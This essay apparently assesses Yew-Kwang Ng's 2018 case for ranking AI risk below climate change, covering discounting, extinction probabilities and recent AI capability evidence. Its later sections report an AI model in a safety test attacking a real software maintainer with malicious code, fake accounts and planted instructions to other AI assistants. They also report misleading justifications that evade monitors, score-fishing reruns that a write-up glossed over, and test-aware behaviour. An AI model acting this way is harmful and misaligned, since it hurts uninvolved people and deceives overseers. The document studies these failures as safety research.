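# Yew-Kwang Ng on artificial intelligence, other new technologies and human extinction

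## Why Ng puts avoiding extinction first

The welfare economist Yew-Kwang Ng regards superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field) as a possible threat to human survival. In 2018 he thought the threat worth researching but was unsure whether it should be a priority yet, and he ranked climate change above it. He based this ranking on a theory he has developed since 1991 about how much people alive today should give up to make human extinction less likely.

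Ng grew up in British-ruled Malaya and chose economics because he hoped to help build a communist society there. Studying economics and hearing news of the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution in China changed his mind. He received his doctorate in Sydney in 1971, then worked at Monash University in Australia and later at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. By 2018 he had published more than 250 refereed papers. Most of the best-known papers are about how to add up the welfare of different people.

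Ng's remarks on AI come from a lecture and an interview in early 2018. He gave the first Atkinson Memorial Lecture at Oxford on 22 February and issued the text that September as a working paper, *Global Extinction and Animal Welfare* (2018). A 2019 version under the same title appeared in the journal *Global Policy*. About a week after the lecture, he recorded an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. Wiblin and Harris (2018) published it in July as *Yew-Kwang Ng on ethics and how to create a much happier world*.

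### Welfare and how to count it

Ng defines welfare as net happiness, which is all of a being's pleasant feelings minus all its unpleasant ones. He values freedom, law and knowledge only for the happiness they bring to people or animals in the long run. He is a total utilitarian, so he thinks the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of welfare, counting everyone's equally. When the future is uncertain, he thinks society should maximise expected welfare, which is calculated by multiplying the welfare in each possible future by its probability and adding up the results.

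Adding up people's happiness requires a common unit, but since the 1930s many economists have avoided comparing one person's happiness with another's. Ng's unit is the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. He told Wiblin that he gives this unit the same moral weight in everyone, and that he derives this from an axiom: if at least half of a society prefers X to Y, and nobody prefers Y to X, society should prefer X. Suppose fifty people in a hundred would each gain one noticeable step from X, while the other fifty would lose too little to notice. Under the axiom, society should prefer X, whichever fifty people gain.

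Wiblin asked whether some people might perceive their own happiness more finely. Ng answered that people differ in how well they can taste a grain of sugar in coffee, but that a barely noticeable change in feeling is the same for everyone. This answer will satisfy only those who already believe that such changes are equally large in different people, which is much of what his opponents doubt.

### Two discount rates

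Economists mark down future consumption at a yearly rate r, commonly 3 to 5%. One reason is that a dollar invested now becomes 1 + r dollars next year. Ng accepts this for consumption and rejects it for welfare, and an equation from the economist Frank Ramsey's work of 1928 separates the two:

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the yearly growth of consumption per head, and η is the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when consumption rises by 1%. Their product, ηg, is the discount on future dollars because people in the future will probably be richer and get less out of an extra dollar. The rest of r is δ, the discount on welfare itself. If η is 2 and g is 2%, ηg is 4%, so r can be large even when δ is close to zero.

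Ng (2011), in *Consumption tradeoff vs. catastrophes avoidance*, accepts only one reason for a positive δ, which is that future people may never exist to enjoy their welfare. This makes δ the yearly probability that humanity dies out. Some economists also let δ include plain impatience.

The choice of discount rate matters greatly over long periods. In the lecture, Ng considers an income of $10,000 a year, starting 201 years from now and continuing forever. At 5%, the whole stream would be worth $200,000 in 200 years but only $11.56 today. An economist who is only weighing present consumption against future consumption can therefore ignore everything after the second century with little error. Ng thinks this shortcut fails badly for extinction, because most of what extinction would destroy lies beyond those two centuries.

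The table gives the chances of survival that Ng calculated in 2011 for three values of δ. The last column illustrates the case where welfare stays at its present level until extinction, so the expected total is 1/δ years of present welfare.

| Yearly extinction risk (δ) | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | Expected total, in years of present welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
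| 1% | 36.6% | 0.004% | practically nil | 100 |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 10,000 |

Ng places the true value of δ at or below the bottom row. The Stern Review, the economist Nicholas Stern's report on climate change for the British government, used 0.1%, which Ng calls very excessive because it implies a chance of nearly one in ten that humanity dies out within a century. He points out that vertebrate species last two to four million years on average, and that an asteroid a kilometre or more across hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years. But these are natural dangers, and Ng considers man-made ones more threatening. There is no such long record for nuclear weapons and AI. His low δ is therefore partly a forecast that people will act responsibly, and he more or less grants this in the lecture, where he says δ can stay small if they do so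 over the next century or two.

Some writers argue for a high δ from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why no visitors have reached Earth from a galaxy with billions of planets. They suggest that civilisations may die out soon after reaching humanity's present stage. Ng replies that the galaxy is 100,000 light years across and nothing travels faster than light, so few civilisations could have arrived within the lifespan of *Homo sapiens*. He adds that some studies suggest a few may have come after all. Neither point is strong. The galaxy is billions of years old, and a civilisation with a head start of a few million years would have had time to cross it before humans evolved. A better answer is that intelligent life may be very rare, in which case the absence of visitors is little evidence of how long civilisations last.

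### Risks that people can reduce

Ng objects to analysts who take δ as fixed, because a sacrifice made for the future may itself lower δ. He gives the example of a house threatened by a bushfire, whose owner has less reason to redecorate the living room but more reason to clear the brush outside. If δ were fixed, a high risk of extinction would count against every sacrifice for the future, because the future would probably not arrive. Ng gives the same answer to a reviewer of his 2011 paper, who noticed that a fixed δ would leave low-lying island states, which have the most to fear from rising seas, with the least reason to fight climate change.

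In *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy* (2016), Ng reports an unexpected result: a higher probability of extinction can make people either more or less willing to reduce it. A simple example, again assuming constant welfare, helps explain why a higher risk can weaken the case for acting. If the yearly risk of extinction is 0.02%, a policy that cuts it by 0.01 percentage points doubles the expected future from 5,000 years of present welfare to 10,000. If the risk is 0.11%, the same cut extends the expected future from 909 years to 1,000, a gain about 55 times smaller, because other dangers will probably cause extinction anyway.

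The pattern reverses when a policy removes a danger completely. Against an unavoidable background risk of 0.01%, removing a danger of 0.01% adds 5,000 years, and removing one of 0.1% adds about 9,100. So the benefit of a measure depends a good deal on how much of the danger it can remove, whether the danger comes from the climate or from a new technology.

Ng tried out the distinction in a simulation with three policies:

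- Under business as usual, consumption grows by 2% a year for the next century.
- A moderate cut in emissions slows this growth to 1.5%, speeds up growth in the following century and leaves the risk of extinction alone.
- A stronger cut slows growth to 1.4% and takes 0.01 percentage points off the yearly extinction risk from the second century onwards.

Expected welfare was about 3,412 units for business as usual, 3,396 for the moderate cut and 5,014 for the strong one. The strong cut produced less welfare than business as usual in each of the first two centuries, and its whole advantage came later.

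Nearly all of that advantage comes from the extinction risks Ng assumes after year 200, which are 0.04% a year without the strong policy and 0.03% with it. Welfare grows by 0.01% a year in both cases, so the policy reduces the difference between risk and growth from 0.03% to 0.02%. The sum is roughly one divided by that difference, so it rises from about 3,300 to 5,000. Ng presents the exercise as illustrative and did not estimate the risks from climate science.

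A second run, with faster growth in welfare, gives the strong policy about a twofold lead over business as usual. Ng's figures show almost a threefold lead because they mistakenly reuse the first run's far-future figure for business as usual, 3,209, where his formula gives 4,834. The conclusion still holds, but small changes in rates that nobody can measure greatly change the size of the benefit.

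Ng uses happiness surveys to argue that giving up some economic growth would reduce welfare far less than extinction would. People in most countries rate their happiness at 7 or more out of 10, and Ng reads the surveys as finding that consumption beyond a moderate level of comfort adds little happiness, especially for society as a whole, where one person's gain in status is another's loss. He concedes that most surveys use scales with a fixed top, which may partly explain why extra consumption appears to add so little.

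### Huge but finite

In his first paper on the subject, *Should we be very cautious or extremely cautious ...?*, Ng (1991) had already addressed whether the great value of the future means we should give up everything for it. He distinguishes two attitudes to nuclear power, genetic engineering and other undertakings that might destroy humanity. An extremely cautious person refuses anything that lowers the chance of survival at all, unless the gain is infinite, while a very cautious person accepts even a small risk only for a large gain.

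Which attitude is right depends on whether expected welfare is infinite. Suppose welfare is now W a year and grows at a rate i, while the chance of survival shrinks at a rate δ. Expected welfare is then W/(δ − i) if δ is larger than i, and infinite otherwise. When Ng wrote, world population was growing by more than 1% a year, and he put δ at perhaps 0.01%. On those figures expected welfare is infinite, so any risk to survival, however small, carries an infinite expected loss. Even people who cared a thousand times more about themselves than about their descendants would have to behave like saints, since a thousandth of infinity is still infinite.

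Ng answers that the growth cannot last. At 1% a year, population would multiply by more than 10<sup>86</sup> in 20,000 years, and the visible universe has only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Spaceships travelling at the speed of light would not help for long. Doubling the travel time multiplies the reachable matter by eight, but steady percentage growth eventually overtakes any such increase. Happiness per person is also limited, because a human brain can enjoy only so much. Genetic engineering might raise that limit a million or even a trillion times, but at some point more happiness would need more brain tissue, and matter would run out again.

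Expected welfare is therefore enormous but finite, so people may accept a small risk of extinction from a technology that offers a large enough gain. Under these limits, a yearly risk of extinction that stays above zero is enough to keep expected welfare finite. But if the risk could fall towards zero for good, Ng's argument would require the universe itself to run down, and in 1991 he admitted that nobody could say for certain whether the universe is a closed system.

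Ng uses the same step to reply to the economist Martin Weitzman, whose 2009 "dismal theorem" implies that society should be willing to sacrifice all its current consumption to avert a catastrophic fall in future consumption. The theorem relies on an extra dollar becoming immeasurably valuable to people who have almost nothing. In the lecture, Ng objects that if the total utility of the whole world is finite, no marginal utility can be infinite. This is false. If utility is the square root of consumption, for example, then at zero consumption utility is zero but marginal utility is infinite. But a finite total does mean that no actual improvement can have infinite value, which is enough for Ng's argument. He also points out that a generation that gave up all its consumption would die, leaving no later generations.

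### Population ethics and a fuller model

Someone who rejects the total view has less reason to follow Ng. On the average view, a longer future adds value only if it makes the average life better. Ng rejects this view because it can count the arrival of extra happy people as a loss, even when nobody else is worse off. The total view has a well-known difficulty too, the Repugnant Conclusion that a vast population of lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller, very happy one. Ng accepts that conclusion as a matter of pure morality, but allows people to favour themselves and refuse to sacrifice their own welfare to bring it about.

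He also thinks that preventing extinction stays important on the average view, and that taking this view would only lower the growth rate of welfare in his simulation. That amounts to averaging welfare within each year and then adding up the years. Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2017), in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, instead tested averaging over everyone who ever lives.

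They built extinction into a model of the climate and the economy. They took a background risk of 0.1% a year from the Stern Review and added a fixed amount for each degree of warming above the first. They had little evidence for the size of that amount, so they tried many values from zero to one percentage point. They then compared business as usual with emission paths that hold warming to 3°C or 2°C, applying no discount for impatience.

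If ordinary climate damage is left out, a total utilitarian with a moderate aversion to inequality would prefer business as usual to the 3°C path only if warming added nothing to the risk of extinction. An added risk of one in ten million a year per degree was enough to reverse that preference. When ordinary damage was included and all three paths were compared, the total view favoured 2°C at every level of inequality aversion once the added risk reached one in a million, while the average view did so only once it reached one in ten thousand. Population ethics therefore matters most when the risk is very small. The journal version, *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity* (2020), likewise reports that a preference for large populations favours the most ambitious policy.

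This supports Ng's argument, which still holds with a background risk ten times higher than he thinks reasonable, provided that warming does raise the risk of extinction. Méjean and colleagues also found that the model had to cover at least 10,000 years. A shorter horizon could make business as usual wrongly appear better, which is the mistake Ng had warned about. Cutting emissions stopped being worthwhile when each degree of warming added more than 50 percentage points to the yearly risk, because future generations were then so unlikely to exist that the present one had little reason to consume less.

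## What Ng said about the danger from superintelligent AI

In the Atkinson lecture, Ng names three man-made dangers as particularly worrying: nuclear war followed by a nuclear winter, a superintelligent AI that takes over the world, and catastrophic climate change. He leaves nuclear war aside for lack of time and expertise. He discusses AI for a couple of pages and admits that his knowledge of it is limited. The abstracts of the working paper and Ng's 2019 journal version share a sentence describing a brief discussion of whether AI "may threaten our survival soon".

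Ng accepts the central argument of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), but he doubts that the danger will come soon. In this argument, an AI that could improve itself might do so repeatedly at computer speed and quickly become vastly superior to humans. If its goals conflicted with ours, it might destroy us as people destroy termites, or, if programmed to make as many paper clips as possible, use our atoms to make them. Ng thinks that the AI of 2018 was far from improving itself, and he suspects that a machine without a mind cannot have real goals.

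### Machines that improve themselves

Ng's examples of current AI are a chess program that learns from the games it plays and Erica, Hiroshi Ishiguro's conversational robot, which had just made headlines as a news anchor. In his view, programs control both, and their intelligence is essentially that of a hand calculator. He expects the same of their more advanced successors. He also quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

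No AI system could improve itself in 2018, so Ng was right about AI at the time, but his comparison with calculators was already weak. Engineers specify every step of a calculator's work, but for a learning system they specify only how it should adjust itself, and its abilities come from training. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from only the rules and games against itself. Ng may have meant only that calculators and AI systems are both machines that carry out instructions. That is still true, but it doesn't show how capable an AI system can become.

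METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their progress by a "time horizon". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

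The trend is more certain than the number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62.

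Models did much worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so this weakness is an obstacle to an AI improving itself without help.

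Ng's claim is about AI's ability to advance AI, which a time horizon doesn't measure directly. METR studied this more directly at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

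The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could carry out a whole research project alone (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Each model had to invent a new technique for post-training, the stage that refines a model after its initial training. Epoch compared the results with a recent technique by human researchers that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

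Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain after Epoch adjusted for how much Sol's method slowed training, and it seems to have done so by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and the transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Two newer models that had probably memorised the human paper also fell short of its results.

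Epoch's test covers a single research problem, so it is a poor guide to how far away full automation is. Its result is also compatible with METR's finding, since an AI assistant can double a research team's speed without being able to replace the team. Ng's statement that AI is "far from" improving itself is nevertheless out of date, because AI is probably already speeding up its own development at one leading company, though people still have to supply some of the ideas and check the results.

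Whether ability would then explode depends on how the time needed to double it changes. Suppose the first doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The times add up to 12/(1 − 0.75) = 48 months, so ability would grow without limit within four years unless something else stopped it. If each doubling instead takes a quarter longer than the last, progress slows down, even with AI doing all the research.

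Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers which of these is more likely. Better AI supplies more research labour, but research also needs computing power for experiments. The doubling of speed at Anthropic is evidence against the view, common among economists, that a shortage of computing power would prevent any large acceleration, though the shortage could still limit it later. Davidson therefore now expects AI research to become fully automated much sooner than before, but is only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. The evidence still supports Ng's claim that competence "may explode quickly", but not a stronger claim.

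### Goals without a mind

Ng also doubts whether an AI could have preferences or intentions without a mind. He thinks a chess program's apparent goals differ in kind from those of a conscious agent. He quotes the science writer Michael Chorost, who argued in 2016 that an AI without feelings could not "want to do anything at all".

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, gives the usual reply. It calls the fear of AI becoming conscious and evil a myth, and says the actual worry is that AI will become competent while its goals conflict with ours. Ng answers that this worry may depend on the supposed myth, because a system that wants nothing may have no goals to conflict with ours.

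His earlier work on animals may explain why he found this natural. In his 1995 paper *Towards Welfare Biology*, Ng argued that a species can be conscious only if its behaviour is plastic, meaning that its members can adapt what they do instead of following fixed responses. Consciousness presumably uses energy, and natural selection would not keep it in a creature that had no use for it. Someone who considers flexible behaviour necessary for feeling has an obvious reason to think that a pre-programmed calculator feels nothing. This connection is an inference, because the lecture's passage on AI does not mention the 1995 paper.

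The same test is less reassuring about the AI of 2026, which can work for hours on an unfamiliar problem and change its approach when one fails. Rigid behaviour is therefore no longer a reason to rule out feeling in machines, though flexible behaviour does not make them conscious. Ng did argue in 1995 that all plastic species are conscious, but he derived this from assumptions about evolved animals, and engineers may be able to produce flexible behaviour by other means.

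Later in the passage Ng concedes that a machine without feelings could have an effective "motivation" like that of a guided missile, and that someone might program it wrongly, so that it might become very competent at something that harms people. This concession weakens his earlier argument considerably, because a missile can kill people without having any desires. Safety therefore depends on what a system does in pursuit of its target, regardless of what it feels.

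One example is an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. In July 2026 AISI gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

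In the worst of them, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by corrupting software the target uses. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, add that the model also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with planted instructions. The attack did no real-world harm.

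AISI had set the goal, and the model chose a harmful way to reach it. This shows that an AI system can carry out a long and deceptive plan against people nobody told it to attack. The case is closer to Ng's misdirected missile than to a machine with its own ambitions, and it is not evidence that an AI would try to take over the world.

A defender of Chorost might reply that Mythos 5 could do this because it has feelings. That would be consistent with Chorost's claim, but it would contradict Ng's belief that machine feeling is centuries away. If Mythos 5 has no feelings, Chorost's claim is false in the only sense that matters for safety. Ng therefore cannot rely on both claims for reassurance, whether or not the model has feelings.

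### When machines might feel

Ng writes that it will take "at least many centuries" for AI to have feelings and true motivation, if this is possible at all. He argues that because nobody knows how feelings arise in humans, nobody could soon program them into a machine.

This assumes that feelings would have to be programmed on purpose. Natural selection produced them in animals without anyone understanding how they work, and AI training regularly produces abilities that no engineer knows how to program directly. Training might produce feelings by accident if they come with some way of processing information, but if they depend on living cells, digital computers may never have them. Ng says that the relation between mind and matter has gone unsolved for thousands of years, and that this makes the risk from AI very difficult to evaluate. That is a reason to be very uncertain about dates, but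 it doesn't support a minimum of many centuries.

AI researchers who expect machines to have feelings expect this much earlier. In a 2025 survey by Noemi Dreksler and colleagues, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 582 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by certain dates. The median estimates were 1% for 2024, 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. The median estimate of the chance that such systems would never exist was 10%.

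These are opinions, and building AI systems does not make anyone an authority on consciousness. Ng had already written that it would be unfair to expect an AI researcher to solve the problem of mind and matter. Subjective experience is also broader than welfare in Ng's sense, because a system might perceive colours without enjoying or suffering anything. The survey therefore cannot refute his estimate, but it makes his confidence that machine feeling is many centuries off look unusual, since the median researcher thinks AI with subjective experience is more likely than not by 2100.

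### Whether abler machines would be kinder

Ng also takes a hopeful argument from Chorost. The philosopher Peter Singer has compared reasoning to an escalator, because people who start to justify their conduct to others find that the same reasons apply to strangers, and eventually to animals. Chorost expects this process to make societies more benevolent "regardless of species origin". Ng concludes that this would "ensure" that AI more competent than humans is not harmful.

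Ng's own lecture contains a counterexample to this argument. Humans reason far better than chickens and pigs, yet Ng makes animal suffering his second global priority because people could greatly reduce it at little or no cost and have not. The argument also gives no protection against the kind of AI he considers possible sooner. Singer's escalator applies to beings who ask themselves what they ought to value, whereas this AI would simply pursue a target, as a guided missile does.

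AISI's follow-up experiments provide some direct evidence. During long tasks, an AI agent periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added statements implying that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

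After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After sixteen, it still attacked in every sample. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where their answers described the attack as harmful. The result depends partly on the question's wording, since only three models showed a clear gap when asked only whether the maintainer was real.

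So a model can give the right moral answer and act against it. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have carried over well to direct questions but poorly to long, difficult tasks. The experiment does not rule out that better reasoning could make AI systems behave better on the whole, but it is strong evidence against the idea that competence alone would make them safe.

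### Containing a misdirected machine

Ng expects people to find it easier to prevent catastrophes from a misdirected machine than from one with a mind of its own. People did stop the damage in a July 2026 incident at UK AISI. *Incident Report* states that AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July and traced them to the agents under test. AISI has since taken ordinary precautions, as Ng would have predicted, by tightening its security and no longer giving models internet access by default in such tests.

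Other findings are harder to reconcile with his view. In one version of the replay, the researchers added a section to the summary with an explicit instruction not to attack, but Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The model also gave bad reasons for thinking its targets were not real. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although human programmers who use AI assistants keep such files too. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

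Unlike a missile, an AI can generate excuses that mislead whoever is monitoring it. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a separate incident involving Mythos 5. The company's monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour, because its faulty reasoning would have made the behaviour seem justified. Ng imagines a machine that has become "very competent" through a programming error. The more competent the machine is, the less its makers can count on noticing the error in time.

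Newer models may be safer. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays. But its reasoning also mentioned more often that someone might be testing its alignment, and models that recognise a test generally do not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement. If so, Opus 5.5 might behave worse on a real task than in the replays.

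## Why Ng ranked AI below climate change

Ng ranked AI below climate change partly because he thought the danger from AI was distant and partly because of the side effects of drawing attention to each problem. In the lecture, he writes that drawing attention to catastrophic climate change has mostly good side effects, while doing the same for superintelligent AI could bring "premature/counterproductive regulation" and hold back a technology that will probably provide huge benefits. He suggests it may be better to concentrate on priorities such as climate change for now and leave AI "largely for the future", though he does not want to discourage anyone from researching it.

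### The case for climate change

Ng thinks climate change is very unlikely to cause extinction soon, but he worries about warming that feeds on itself. Melting ice exposes dark water that absorbs more sunlight, dry forests burn and release carbon, and warmer oceans may release methane from beneath the sea floor. He argues that nobody can rule out this process ending in extinction. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, he considers even a 0.1% chance of extinction unacceptable, and compares humanity to an air passenger who would change flights on hearing of a 1% chance of a bomb on board.

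He also thinks climate change is urgent. He told Wiblin that after another 50 or 60 years of business as usual, it might be too late to avoid a tipping point. Economists already had a remedy for climate change in 2018, a tax on emissions, while AI safety had no comparable remedy. The damage done by an extra tonne of carbon dioxide is hard to estimate, so Ng proposes taxing it at no less than the cost of preventing or removing that tonne. He calculates that the revenue would more than pay for the best amount of clean-up.

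### Where the warning about regulation came from

Ng took the phrase about regulation from Holden Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Karnofsky, writing for the grant-making Open Philanthropy Project, thought regulating AI at that time would probably be unhelpful or even harmful. Rules might slow down systems that did a lot of good and posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. Talk of danger might also make AI researchers who opposed regulation hostile to the subject.

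But Karnofsky announced in his post that Open Philanthropy would make AI risk a major priority. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would transform the world within 20 years, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. He therefore committed more senior staff time to AI than to any other cause. Ng repeated Karnofsky's warning about bad regulation but left out his plan to limit that danger, which was to work closely with AI researchers and to consider funding careful analysis of whether and when governments should step in, even if the answer was that they should not.

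### The exchange with Wiblin

Wiblin asked Ng about nuclear war, new diseases and AI, saying it might be possible to make more progress on these because people pay less attention to them than to climate change. Ng said he needed more time to study them and could be persuaded. He thought climate change must be a main focus, though perhaps not the only one, because preventing it is "99.999%" likely to do good in the medium term even if it would never have caused extinction. Wiblin offered preventing deaths from air pollution as an example of this good, and Ng agreed.

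The percentage is a figure of speech, but the point is reasonable, since cleaner energy is worth having anyway. It does not answer Wiblin's question, however, which was where additional effort would achieve most. That depends on how much effort others already make. If each doubling of spending on a danger reduces it by the same amount, an extra $1 million would achieve nearly a hundred times as much in a field that has $10 million as in one that has $1 billion. The benefits Ng mentions may even weaken his case, because they give people who never think about extinction a reason to pay for climate policy.

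Ng (2020), in *Effective altruism despite the second-best challenge*, later considered how far altruists should count indirect effects. The second-best challenge is that when some of an economy's faults cannot be corrected, correcting another may make matters worse. Ng concludes that altruists can still raise expected welfare by concentrating on the areas that society manages worst, and by counting indirect effects when they have enough information. By this reasoning, he can count bad regulation against working on AI. But the same reasoning also favours work on neglected problems, and in 2018 there was little information about what AI regulation would do.

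### Ng's own theory applied to AI

Ng's theory implies a way to compare policies:

net value = (cut in extinction probability × future welfare) + side effects − cost

Ng never did this calculation for AI, so the following calculations use his assumptions but are not his. At his upper estimate of the yearly extinction risk, 0.01%, the expected future is worth 10,000 years of present world welfare. Suppose a policy reduces one year's world welfare by 1%. Ignoring side effects, the benefit offsets this loss if the policy cuts the probability of extinction by 0.01/10,000, or one in a million. Ng used the same number in the interview, saying that even a cut of 0.0001% would have huge implications for welfare.

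How hard this is to achieve depends on how likely AI is to cause extinction. If the chance is 10%, the policy has to remove only a hundred-thousandth of the danger. If the chance is one in 10,000, it has to remove 1%. Every policy at that price would fail only if the chance were below one in a million.

Published estimates are far above that level. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the economist and politician Andrew Leigh cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the coming century at one in six. AI accounts for about 10 percentage points of this and engineered pandemics for about 3, leaving roughly 4 for everything else, including climate change. Leigh also cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction,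 or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

These estimates are personal judgements about something that has never happened, and they may be much too high. Even if Ord's figure for AI were a thousand times too high, though, a policy that removed 1% of the danger would still break even.

Other economists have reached similar conclusions. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) modelled futures ranging from extinction to extreme abundance. By Leigh's summary, they found that even an unlikely catastrophe can justify substantial spending on safety, and that under some assumptions people would prefer not to develop the technology at all. Leigh also cites a model by the economist Charles Jones that gives no weight to future generations. Its baseline version still supports spending more than 8% of GDP a year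 on reducing AI risk, so the case for acting does not depend on Ng's assumption of a very long future.

None of this proves that AI should rank above climate change, because climate policy can pass the same test. Ranking them requires an estimate of how much each policy reduces the risk for a given cost, and Ng offers none for AI. But if Ord is even roughly right, AI poses more risk to remove, and Wiblin's point about neglect suggests that the first efforts would achieve more there.

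### When side effects would decide the matter

A policy's side effects matter most when it barely changes the risk of extinction. If cleaner air raised world welfare by 1% for a century, the total gain would equal one year of present welfare, as much as the gain from cutting extinction risk by one in 10,000. If AI safety work in 2018 could cut that risk by only a few parts in a million at a similar cost, Ng was right to prefer climate policy.

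It may have achieved no more than that. Karnofsky admitted that work on a technology possibly more than a century away "could easily be futile", and he had once believed that future AI would be too different for current research to help. Ng can also point out that people could act later instead, with better knowledge. He recommends largely leaving asteroids to the future because a big impact is unlikely any time soon.

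Karnofsky replied that some problems were already concrete enough to study. For example, a system trained to maximise a reward signal might learn to tamper with the signal, and might do so only after it had passed its safety tests. He also thought a research field takes a long time to build. Waiting is safe only if there is time to build the field before the danger arrives, and AI is probably already speeding up its own development at one leading company. Ng's defence was therefore much stronger in 2018 than it is now.

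A policy could also make extinction more likely. If strict rules moved research to places that take less care, the first term of the formula would be negative, and a one-in-a-million increase in extinction risk would do as much harm as losing 1% of a year's world welfare. This is a good reason to be careful with legislation, but a weaker objection to safety research, which Ng was happy to see continue.

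On Ng's assumptions, the delay to AI's benefits is a small loss, even though it sounds like the most serious one. If AI would double world welfare for the rest of humanity's future, extinction would destroy the equivalent of 20,000 years of welfare at its present level, while a year's delay would lose one. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than one in 20,000. Larger benefits make little difference, because they also increase what extinction would destroy. A year's delay would lose less than one ten-thousandth of expected future welfare, however large the benefits are.

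Regulation that permanently prevented the benefits would be far worse. Losing a permanent doubling of welfare would halve the expected value of the future, which only an enormous cut in risk could justify. Ng's argument therefore holds only if regulation is both harmful and very hard to reverse.

In the lecture, Ng also says the case for protecting the environment is clear, even if doing so slows growth from 1.5% to 1.4% a year, which would leave people about a quarter poorer after 300 years than they would otherwise be. By the same reasoning, he should accept a similar sacrifice to make AI safer, if it reduced the risk as much.

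A better argument against delay is that AI might help people survive other dangers. *Differential technological development*, a post on how the speed of AI progress affects catastrophic risks, makes this point about very advanced AI. By Ord's figures, the risk from dangers other than AI is about 7% over the century, or roughly 0.07% a year. If advanced AI would remove all of that risk, each year of delay would mean another 0.07% of risk. Even then, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it removed more than about one hundredth of Ord's 10% risk from AI.

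Whether a year's delay would achieve that depends on how people used the time. Leigh thinks closer scrutiny of AI systems that help build their successors could be worth a modest delay.

### A tiny chance

Ng writes that superintelligent AI is so important that "even a tiny chance of relevancy" should not stop people from taking it seriously, but on the next page he advises leaving it largely for the future. These are compatible if taking AI seriously means studying it without yet making it a priority, and Ng does say that research and safeguards may be prudent.

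Ng is much less patient about climate change than about AI. In the abstract of *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy*, he argues that small and uncertain probabilities of extinction justify "immediate and strong actions". If a 0.1% chance of extinction from warming is unacceptable, so is a 0.1% chance from AI, since removing either would be worth ten years of present world welfare.

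Ng could answer that the air passenger changes flights because another flight is available at little cost. Clean energy is a fairly good substitute for coal, but nothing obvious would replace the benefits of advanced AI. This difference justifies different policies for climate change and AI, and perhaps more caution about banning AI, but it does not justify putting off work on AI safety.

### Regulation since 2018

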